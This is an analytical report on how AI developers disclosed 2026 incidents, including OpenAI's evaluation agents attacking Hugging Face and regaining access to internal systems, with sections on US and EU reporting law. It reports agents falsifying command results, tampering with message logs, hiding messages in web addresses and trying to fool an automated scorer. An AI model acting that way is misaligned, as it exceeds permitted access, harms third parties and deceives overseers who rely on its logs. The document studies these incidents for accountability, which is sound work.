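Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, since a public collection of working jailbreaks would mostly help people who want to use them. The Forum also argues that companies will stop sharing if they expect penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. That is probably true, but the same argument would equally justify withholding an embarrassing incident that the public ought to hear about.

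The clearest reported use of the channel in 2026 concerned model copying rather than escaped agents. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using it to detect Chinese competitors that trained models on the output of American ones. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. US officials have estimated that this copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, so members had a strong commercial reason to cooperate.

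There is no public evidence that members used the channel for the July and August incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed nothing about the incidents as of September, and OpenAI's August account credited CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research without mentioning the Forum. This proves little because the channel is confidential, and the agreement was broad enough to cover an autonomous hacking attack.

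From what is known, though, OpenAI's short public statement seems to have done more to alert other developers than the Forum's private channel, which was built for that purpose. Anthropic began searching its records two days after the statement, and OpenAI learned from Irregular about the break-in that occurred during Irregular's test. Hugging Face, JFrog and Irregular were not members of the Forum, so a warning sent only through it would not have reached them.

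OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, citing Bloomberg). The three companies also plan to form their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

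The Indian Express reported that OpenAI wants to work with other developers, researchers and regulators on more objective criteria for what to disclose. Common criteria would make disclosure less damaging to a company's reputation, because a company that reports ten incidents looks much less reckless if its rivals have to count theirs the same way.

### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a single text, *Joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic on recent advances in cryptography*, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face had each signed their own in the summer. The statement reports that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was a discovery rather than an incident, and the statement describes no break-in or affected party. The weaknesses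 are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. OpenAI and Anthropic say the US post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

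The companies did not name an algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, citing Axios, describes the statement as an attempt to calm fears about encryption and coordinate what the companies said.

The usual obstacles to disclosure hardly applied here. Neither company had harmed anyone, and they revealed few trade secrets because they left out their methods. Since they signed together, neither had to explain why its rival seemed to know more.

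But in their joint account, OpenAI and Anthropic do not say whether they found the same weakness, which separate accounts might have revealed. When three companies described Rapid Reset in 2023, readers could see that they were all describing the same technique. If OpenAI and Anthropic "separately found" different weaknesses, neither discovery confirms the other.

### HAWK and the case for withholding

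Four months earlier, Anthropic had published a cryptographic discovery in full detail. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. Claude Mythos Preview had worked on the attack for about 60 hours. HAWK's designers withdrew the method the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

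Publication was clearly right in that case. HAWK was only a candidate in NIST's competition for post-quantum standards, and eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* confirms that no working system used it. The details were therefore of no use to an attacker, and the designers and NIST needed them to judge the scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that AI was getting good at this work at an ideal time because the world is still choosing its new standards.

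The December weaknesses, by contrast, affect cryptography that people are using now. Organisations can adopt an existing replacement without knowing how the attack works. Publishing the method would therefore help attackers a great deal and most defenders only a little. The companies could reasonably have withheld it even without the government's involvement.

The decision to leave out the algorithm's name is harder to judge. The name would help a bank with thousands of systems to convert decide which to convert first. Leaving it out also encourages guessing. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*. The companies could have ruled out a few important algorithms themselves, although each one would have narrowed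 an attacker's search.

The companies also set no date for publishing the rest. The embargo would naturally end once most of the internet has switched, which could take many years. They could easily have promised to review the decision at fixed intervals.

### Checking a claim whose evidence is secret

Outsiders could check the attack on HAWK by running it. Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could hand over the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers keys. Anthropic's other July result, a faster attack on a reduced version of the cipher AES, is harder to test this way. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to read the theorem and check that it states what the authors claim.

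None of this is possible for the December findings, so the public has to rely on someone who has seen the evidence. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Like the companies, it saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation is substantial support because the agency is part of GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking service, and does not stand to gain from selling shares.

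However, the US government briefed the agency, and the public does not know whether the agency's mathematicians worked through the attack themselves or reviewed an American assessment. If they reviewed an assessment, there has been one government check, not two. The companies' behaviour is some further evidence of the weakness, since they would be unlikely to rush an expensive migration if they doubted it.

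They could offer more without revealing the method. A company can publish a hash of its paper, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, and release the paper years later. Anyone could then confirm that the company had written that paper by the date of the hash, though not that the paper was correct. If the attack is practical to run, outsiders could also create a new key and challenge the company to break it. Breaking it would reveal which algorithm is weak, so the company might do so only in front of a few trusted cryptographers.

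The British confirmation covers the mathematics but not how the companies behaved. OpenAI and Anthropic say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check that without the discovery dates. A foreign government might be able to infer from exact dates how quickly unreleased models are improving, but the dates would do little to help anyone find the attack. At a minimum, the companies could have stated how many days passed between each discovery and their report to the government.

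## What the published accounts leave out

Like the cryptography statement, the accounts of the year's actual incidents have gaps, some well justified and some hard to explain.

### Five organisations compared

The table grades what five organisations published on ten facts a reader would want after an incident. "Given" means the organisation stated the fact, even if the statement later proved wrong. A dash marks a fact that only another company could have known at first hand.

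| | OpenAI, August | Hugging Face, July | Anthropic, July and September | AISI, August | Irregular, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | Partial | — | Partial | Given | Absent |
| Instructions given | Absent | — | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Safeguards switched off | Given | — | Partial | Given | Absent |
| Time to detect | Given | Partial | Given | Given | Absent |
| Time to notify | Partial | Partial | Given | Partial | Absent |
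| Affected parties named | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent |
| Root cause | Partial | Given | Given | Partial | Partial |
| Earlier warnings | Given | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Evidence released | Partial | Given | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Outside check | Partial | Partial | Partial | Absent | Absent |

Only OpenAI reported earlier warnings. This makes OpenAI look worse than the others, which is a little unfair, because "absent" in that row could mean that no alarm went off, that nobody went back to check, or that the organisation knew of a warning and didn't disclose it. A statement that staff had looked for earlier alerts and found none would remove the ambiguity.

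The published accounts also give only patchy detail about the agents' instructions, which matter a good deal in assigning blame. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which compared the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, expects the legal questions to centre on authority, attribution, accountability and evidence. Nobody can judge whether an agent exceeded its authority without knowing what its operator told it to do. Anthropic came closest to disclosing those instructions when it published the transcript of its Mythos 5 run.

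Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins but did not give the exact model, the victims' names or the notice dates. In its account of the Medicare breach, OpenAI described the question it had asked the model but did not name the model. It did not describe the question it had asked in the Hugging Face attack.

### The gaps in OpenAI's August report

OpenAI's technical report is thorough about what its agents did to Hugging Face, and ends with a seven-page table of events timed to the minute. It is much vaguer about OpenAI's own choices.

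Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that the published accounts left out the prompt. The ExploitGym test comes with standard templates for the agent's instructions, which a company can use unchanged or customise. OpenAI did not answer her question about the prompt.

OpenAI's experiments after the incident suggest that the prompt was important. They measured how often models attacked infrastructure outside the task. With the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's commercial coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the lighter prompts it uses for research models. OpenAI called these experiments preliminary and did not say how many runs they covered. If instructions and software can change the rate this much, readers need to see the instructions the agents had during the incident.

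The technical report also contains very little in the agents' own words. OpenAI quoted a note from 12 May, in which an agent asked others for a missing file. OpenAI made up a "hypothetical example" to show how agents hid messages in web addresses, although it had tens of thousands of real messages. Forlini points out that OpenAI left out even the messages its staff had shown at Black Hat. Some of the agents' reasoning appears in OpenAI's shorter account and in the outside investigators' report, though OpenAI capped the number of quotations in the investigators' report.

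OpenAI needed evidence of this kind to support its claim that, although agents had tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The outside investigators found falsified command results in about 7% of the transcripts. Both can be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record that agents cannot alter. OpenAI could have shown a falsified result next to the true one, which would also have helped other developers recognise this kind of tampering.

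The most serious gap is that OpenAI does not say which internal team saw the message board in late May, whom that team told, or why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. It says it is reviewing its processes separately but does not promise to publish the result. METR and Redwood Research were not allowed to examine how the staff responded, so no public document explains it.

The explanation may be fairly ordinary. Agents in hacking tests normally scan networks, so the staff may have mistaken the activity for a busy test run. If so, on-call staff at other developers could easily make the same mistake, and an account of how it happened would help them more than another page on the software flaws.

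OpenAI's narrative leaves out two entries in its table of events. One, the earliest in the table, records an agent writing a file to Artifactory on 20 April, before the narrative begins on 8 May. According to Willison, OpenAI said in its Black Hat talk that the training run behind the message board began on 7 May, so the April file probably came from another run, perhaps of another model. The other entry, dated 17 June, refers to agents coordinating on a second copy of Artifactory.

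OpenAI says that two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. It later mentions a third, which regained administrator access to OpenAI's own Artifactory on 19 July. This third model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI reports no tests of Astra itself, though future customers would surely have wanted to see them.

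On the same day, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI does not say in the report whether it has replaced them all.

### What Hugging Face showed

Hugging Face published evidence as well as conclusions. Its post-mortem gives times to the minute and quotes the agents' commands, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Forlini adds that it contains lines of code and material from the company's own systems, whereas OpenAI's report is almost all text. Hugging Face explained this by saying that "the technique matters more than the incident", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

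The detail was useful to other companies, including the security firm Elastic, which used the timeline in its own guidance on detecting such an attack. A defender can search logs for a particular command or file, but can do very little with a statement that agents "expanded their access".

Openness was also easier for Hugging Face because most of the evidence showed somebody else's misconduct. The company was more reserved about its own response. In its notice of 16 July, it wrote that the intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend. It added that it had since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". This suggests that a weekend alert may have waited too long, but Hugging Face did not say so in the notice.

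### Manifold's ledger of 59 incidents

Manifold Security, a company that sells security products for AI, has tried to measure such gaps. Its staff collected publicly reported incidents in which an AI agent took a harmful action its operator had not intended, and checked how fully each disclosure covered a set of details. By 30 October the collection held 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, including escapes from test environments and attacks through the software supply chain.

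IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the incidents reviewed and the exact model and version in 12%. Manifold judged that 92% of the core details about the agents' setup, such as system prompts and reasoning settings, were incomplete or missing. The median time to disclosure was 70 days.

Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". Manifold counts from the agent's first action, so its figure includes delays in both detection and disclosure. According to TechRadar, Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police of 18 July went undetected for 72 days. Anthropic published its report 11 days after that. A company could greatly reduce Manifold's figure by monitoring its agents better, without becoming any more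 willing to disclose incidents.

The ledger covers only reported incidents. Those that companies are still keeping quiet about have no disclosure date, so the true median would be longer. Manifold also benefits commercially from alarming figures, and deciding whether a company has "fully" disclosed a root cause takes judgement. Both are reasons to want its scoring rules. Microsoft's September 2023 post, which gave a detailed but unproven chain of causes, would probably have counted as full disclosure.

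Still, the low figure for models is hard to dismiss. It is easy to check whether a company has named a model and its version, and the developer always knows which ones were involved.

Jack Nelson, security chief of the software company Ivanti, suggested to IT Brew that the public records for software flaws could serve as a rough template. A standard form would show what a company had left out, but would not by itself make companies disclose the most sensitive material. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that existing AI incident databases are voluntary and so usually lack details investigators would need to work out the cause, such as an agent's written reasoning.

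### What investors can find

Listed companies also make disclosures under securities law. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, independent researchers Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether AI incidents appear in them. They started with the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, which is compiled from media coverage. They looked up the organisation that had developed or deployed each system and, where possible, matched it or its parent to a company listed in the United States, which left 307 incidents at 21 companies.

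For each incident, the researchers searched the company's annual, quarterly and urgent reports to the US securities regulator over the following 12 months for mentions of the event, the technology and the type of harm. They also read the sections on risks and legal proceedings in the next annual report.

The companies specifically described four of the 307 incidents. Three more were visible only through a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or an investigation. For 278, the researchers found only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for the other 22 they found nothing related.

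The disclosed cases mostly involved large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car unit.

The general language was often only loosely relevant, and it matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. Investors who read that a company's AI might harm someone cannot tell from this whether it already has.

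The finding that most incidents were not disclosed in filings seems solid. To check their searches, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents they had classed as undisclosed, and found nothing they had missed. With a sample of that size, up to about 7% of the incidents classed as undisclosed could still have been disclosed in a filing. That would add around 20 cases to the seven they found, and about nine in ten incidents would remain undisclosed. The division of the seven disclosed cases is less certain. A second coder disagreed with the first about all three legal cases, and on review the researchers moved one of them into the group with a specific description, which left five cases in that group and two legal cases.

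The study can't show that anyone broke the law. US securities law generally requires companies to report what a reasonable investor would consider important, and few chatbot errors are important to investors in Alphabet, which accounted for 86 of the incidents. The researchers also left out company blogs, press releases and calls with investors, so they would have counted an incident as undisclosed even if a listed company had published a post-mortem as good as Hugging Face's on its website.

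It also barely covers the main cases of 2026. The researchers excluded private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and copied the database on 27 July, before Meta and Google confirmed their break-ins. Repeating the study after OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public would be much more informative.

### Danger to others

Security concerns explain little of what OpenAI left out, although companies have good reason to withhold a working attack until everyone affected has a fix. By 28 July, as Willison noted, JFrog's release notes listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI. In August OpenAI described the agents' techniques in detail but omitted the prompt, which would probably have taught an attacker almost nothing. If OpenAI had been choosing what to cut according to danger, it would have published the prompt and withheld the techniques.

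Withholding details can also make defenders less safe. In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on what it called the first AI-run cyber espionage campaign. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work.

Security specialists, including the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, complained that they could do nothing with the report because it had no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that defenders look for in their own logs to check whether the same intruder has been in their systems.

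An organisation that Anthropic had not identified as a target had no way to check whether it had been attacked too. Anthropic had notified the organisations it knew to be affected and had worked with the authorities, so those in most immediate danger may have received more information than the public did. Published indicators may also have been of limited use, because the attackers relied largely on widely available hacking tools, which leave few distinctive traces, and IP addresses go out of date quickly. In 2023, however, BeyondTrust published the IP addresses of Okta's intruder on the same day as its timeline. Anthropic could have stated that it had no useful indicators, if that was the case.

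### Trade secrets and the privacy of affected parties

Commercial secrecy is a much better explanation for the missing details about OpenAI's prototype. OpenAI disclosed that the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and was trained for persistence and for working with other agents. It also published a chart showing that the model probed its surroundings more over "some part of training", but did not say which part. A competitor could learn something from the full training recipe, and OpenAI had METR's investigators remove similar material.

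OpenAI could still give the missing details to outside evaluators under a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy about training would not prevent it from explaining why staff let a test continue.

Affected parties often have a good claim to anonymity. They did not choose to be attacked, and naming them may lead other intruders to them. OpenAI's "Organization 1" suffered little beyond the misuse of one customer's account, and some of the parties in Anthropic's October report had asked not to be identified. A consistent pseudonym, like OpenAI's, lets readers follow what happened without exposing anyone.

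But a pseudonym identifies a victim only within one company's account. Several developers' models probably attacked the same little-known organisation in Irregular's tests, but outsiders cannot confirm this because nobody has named the victim. The developers could ask the organisation for permission to say that their accounts refer to the same victim. They could also name its industry and country without revealing much.

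### Litigation and legal privilege

Fear of lawsuits best explains why the accounts leave out staff decisions, since a claimant's lawyer could quote any explanation of them. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security firm Trellix, 69% were concerned about their own liability, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026).

US law lets companies keep some of this material out of court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. After a breach, a company will often hire a law firm, which then hires the technical investigators, so that the investigators' work counts as help for the lawyers. CrowdStrike's role assisting OpenAI's lawyers fits this arrangement.

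*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. They found that lawyers often tell investigators to leave out recommendations for improving security, and sometimes tell them not to write a report at all. Lawyers also restrict who inside the company may see the findings, so the engineers who need to repair the system may never read the best account of how it failed.

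Interviews cannot show how common each habit is, and the public does not know what OpenAI's lawyers told CrowdStrike. OpenAI published a long list of planned repairs, so it did not follow the most cautious version of this advice. OpenAI says CrowdStrike validated "key findings" but has not said which ones, and the report contains no statement from CrowdStrike.

Legal privilege doesn't fully excuse these omissions, because it protects communications and not the underlying facts. OpenAI can keep CrowdStrike's memos to its lawyers confidential and still tell the public who saw the June alert, what they knew and why they let the test continue, though publishing those facts might cost it money in court.

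Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose protecting the confidentiality of breach investigations whether or not a lawyer leads them. In return, companies would have to disclose specified technical evidence and analysis. Companies would then have much less reason to route investigations through law firms. To fill the largest gap in OpenAI's report, however, the required disclosures would also have to include staff decisions.

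## What the law required in these cases

No law required OpenAI to fill those gaps, and probably none required it to tell the public about the Hugging Face intrusion. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to tell an authority, and the answer may differ between California and the European Union.

### Three state laws with one definition

Three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, but only California's, SB 53, was in force in July 2026. The other two are New York's RAISE Act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and an Illinois law (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three cover only the most advanced models, known as frontier models, which California defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

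| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | March 2026 (final version) | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | A state agency and the attorney general |

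Illinois's law takes effect in stages, and many of the duties start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In California and Illinois, the reporting deadline is shortened to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell the police or another suitable authority.

The Illinois wording gives a developer less time to finish investigating before it reports. For an incident the law covers, a developer would have three days to report after it had good reason to believe the incident had happened. By comparison, OpenAI spent about a month validating what it knew about the Australian Medicare portal.

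The laws cover very few incidents, though. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI point out that all three states define a "critical safety incident" identically (Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives four categories:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
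- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has become real. A catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

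Nobody was killed or hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Oddly, under this definition, if thieves copied the complete weights of a developer's best model, the developer would have no critical safety incident to report until somebody was hurt or a catastrophe followed.

### Whether the agents' behaviour counted as deception

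Arnold and Llerena considered the deception category in July, when little evidence was public. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, because the agents had tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might also have been using every available means to solve the task without hiding anything.

The August reports strengthen the case that deception occurred, because they describe agents falsifying command results and trying to tamper with message logs. OpenAI says the tampering did not affect the logs its monitors use. That may not matter, since the legal test is whether a model used deception *to* subvert monitoring, and the law does not say that the deception must succeed.

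The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and it is harder to say whether a scorer counts as "controls or monitoring." It belongs to the developer, but it measures performance and doesn't restrain the model or watch for misconduct, so a court could decide either way.

The statute's exception for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so the exception arguably did not apply, as Arnold and Llerena also thought. The requirement that the behavior occur outside such an evaluation is probably the easiest part of the definition to satisfy. Press accounts have made the exception sound broader. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for example, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

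The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" was expected to be the hardest to meet. This intrusion did limited financial harm and fell far short of one that kills 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. Almost any improvement in a model's hacking ability raises that risk a little, so "materially" must exclude some of these small increases.

There is a reasonable counterargument that SB 53 covered the incident. The law lists kinds of conduct that could lead to a catastrophe, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both. The intrusion was small, but the law requires evidence of increased risk, not a disaster, and hundreds of agents cooperating to attack a third party is some evidence of that risk.

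California officials decided that SB 53 did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so he may not have known about the falsified transcripts. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the law.

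The state's governor, Gavin Newsom, also seems to think the law is too narrow. On 18 September he ordered agencies to recommend changes, including an update to the definition to cover loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) gives 16 November as the deadline for the recommendations.

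The officials' conclusion is defensible, mainly because of the catastrophic risk requirement. But a developer has to reach its own conclusion within 15 days, while evidence is still coming in. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only after the developer has established deception and increased risk, which reports are supposed to help officials discover.

### A report the public would not see

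If OpenAI had decided that the incident was reportable, it would have had until 4 August to file, because it connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. SB 53 requires the report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four items for New York.

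OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already disclosed more than that in most respects, although it omitted when the events began. The state form has no question about earlier warnings or who decided to let a test continue.

The public would not have seen the filing either. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the online portal for these reports as confidential, and SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests. State officials may send copies to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but CalMatters (2025) explained before the law took effect that trade secrets may be removed from these copies. From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the incidents.

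This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the law works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An outsider who sees no reports cannot tell whether developers had no incidents to report or failed to report them.

Officials may learn more about unreleased models through another part of SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the emergency office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The summaries are due every three months by default, whether or not anyone has been hurt, and they are also confidential. If OpenAI had assessed its research prototype in this way, California should have received a summary.

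The law prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. A developer with nothing it must report can stay silent, but any public statement it makes about these risks has to meet that standard. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to the Reuters explainer carried by CNA.

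### The European duty to report

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 55 does not mention the public or the affected party.

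The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, as DLA Piper (2025) sets out. An incident or malfunction qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This threshold is lower than California's, because "serious harm to property" could be far less than $1 billion, but it is doubtful that the Hugging Face intrusion met it. Hugging Face recovered, so any disruption was not irreversible. A lawyer could argue that the agents' theft of private code and the cost of rebuilding amounted to serious harm to property. The intrusion might also have violated fundamental rights if the agents had exposed personal data, but the published accounts mostly describe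 test datasets, code and credentials.

The Commission has tried to settle whether break-ins count as serious incidents by stating in guidance that cybersecurity breaches do. Fischer and Presta note that this guidance is not binding, so a company could challenge it in court.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act itself sets no fixed deadline and requires only that companies report incidents "without undue delay".

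Legal writers disagree about whether the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the EU AI Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, hold that it was, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta say the definition arguably does not cover the attack, since it caused none of the listed harms. They cite Bastians and Herbosch's article, although it reaches the opposite conclusion about this incident.

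The view that the break-in was reportable seems somewhat stronger, because the Commission's guidance supports it and the definition includes indirect harm. But the argument depends on treating a break-in at one company as serious harm, and many smaller intrusions by AI agents would be harder to classify that way.

### Models still in testing

OpenAI could also argue that the Act did not yet apply to the model mainly responsible. Article 55's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, as The Next Web explains, and OpenAI never released the research prototype. Some legal experts think models still in testing therefore fall outside the Act, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico.

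A Commission official, however, told the site that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. The official said they start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, "as happened in the case of Hugging Face".

That is a sensible aim for the law, but the text may be hard to read that way. Companies normally place a product on the market by offering it to someone, and losing control of a prototype, as OpenAI did, is not offering it. Punto Informatico expects the broad interpretation to cause the first legal disputes over the Act.

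The Commission may not need to win that argument, because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. Anthropic's July account described only one of its three models as unreleased. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* adds that Article 55 also requires companies to assess and reduce risks from developing their models. A regulator could argue that a company fails in that duty if it tests a model so carelessly that the model attacks strangers, whether or not the company reports the attack on time.

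### From private notices to possible proceedings

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents in July before telling the public. A careful company might report an incident in case a regulator later decides that it should have, so these notices do not show whether the Act required them. The Commission has made such precautionary reporting easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal.

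OpenAI would have met the code's five-day deadline in the Hugging Face case, since it identified its agents on 20 July and published on 21 July. Anthropic knew about three break-ins by 24 July and published on 30 July, so its private notice could have come before or after the deadline. Neither company has published the date of its notice.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The Commission did not name the companies that received them. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict its availability in the EU.

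In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each about the incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies, and how each developer had since changed its risk assessments, KultureGeek reports. It received their replies on 24 November.

These questions go well beyond a first notice. OpenAI could choose what to put in its August report, but it must now answer the Commission accurately or risk a fine. The public may still learn little from the answers, since the Commission has not published them.

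On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Several earlier articles, including those by Fischer and Presta and Punto Informatico, had described the requests as an investigation, but a request for information comes before formal proceedings and does not always lead to them.

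### Securities and data-breach rules

Some US laws require companies in every industry to tell investors or individuals about a security failure, but they covered almost none of the 2026 incidents.

A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. That decision can come well after the company discovers the incident. The disclosure is public and covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, according to CNA.

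OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face were all private companies in July, so the rule did not apply to them. Nvidia, which is listed, agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Even if Nvidia had owned Hugging Face in July, it would have had to report the intrusion only if it judged it important to its own investors. Given Nvidia's size, the intrusion might well not have been. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are also listed, but a few break-ins at small companies during a test are unlikely to be material to either.

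This will change for the AI developers if they sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October. After listing, it would have to consider whether each serious incident is material, and one that led a government to restrict its models could easily be material.

All 50 states also have laws requiring companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and some require them to tell a regulator. These laws come closest to giving an affected person a right to be told. But they depend on what data was exposed, not on how the AI system behaved, so an agent can break into a company and steal its code without anyone having to send a notice. Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data.

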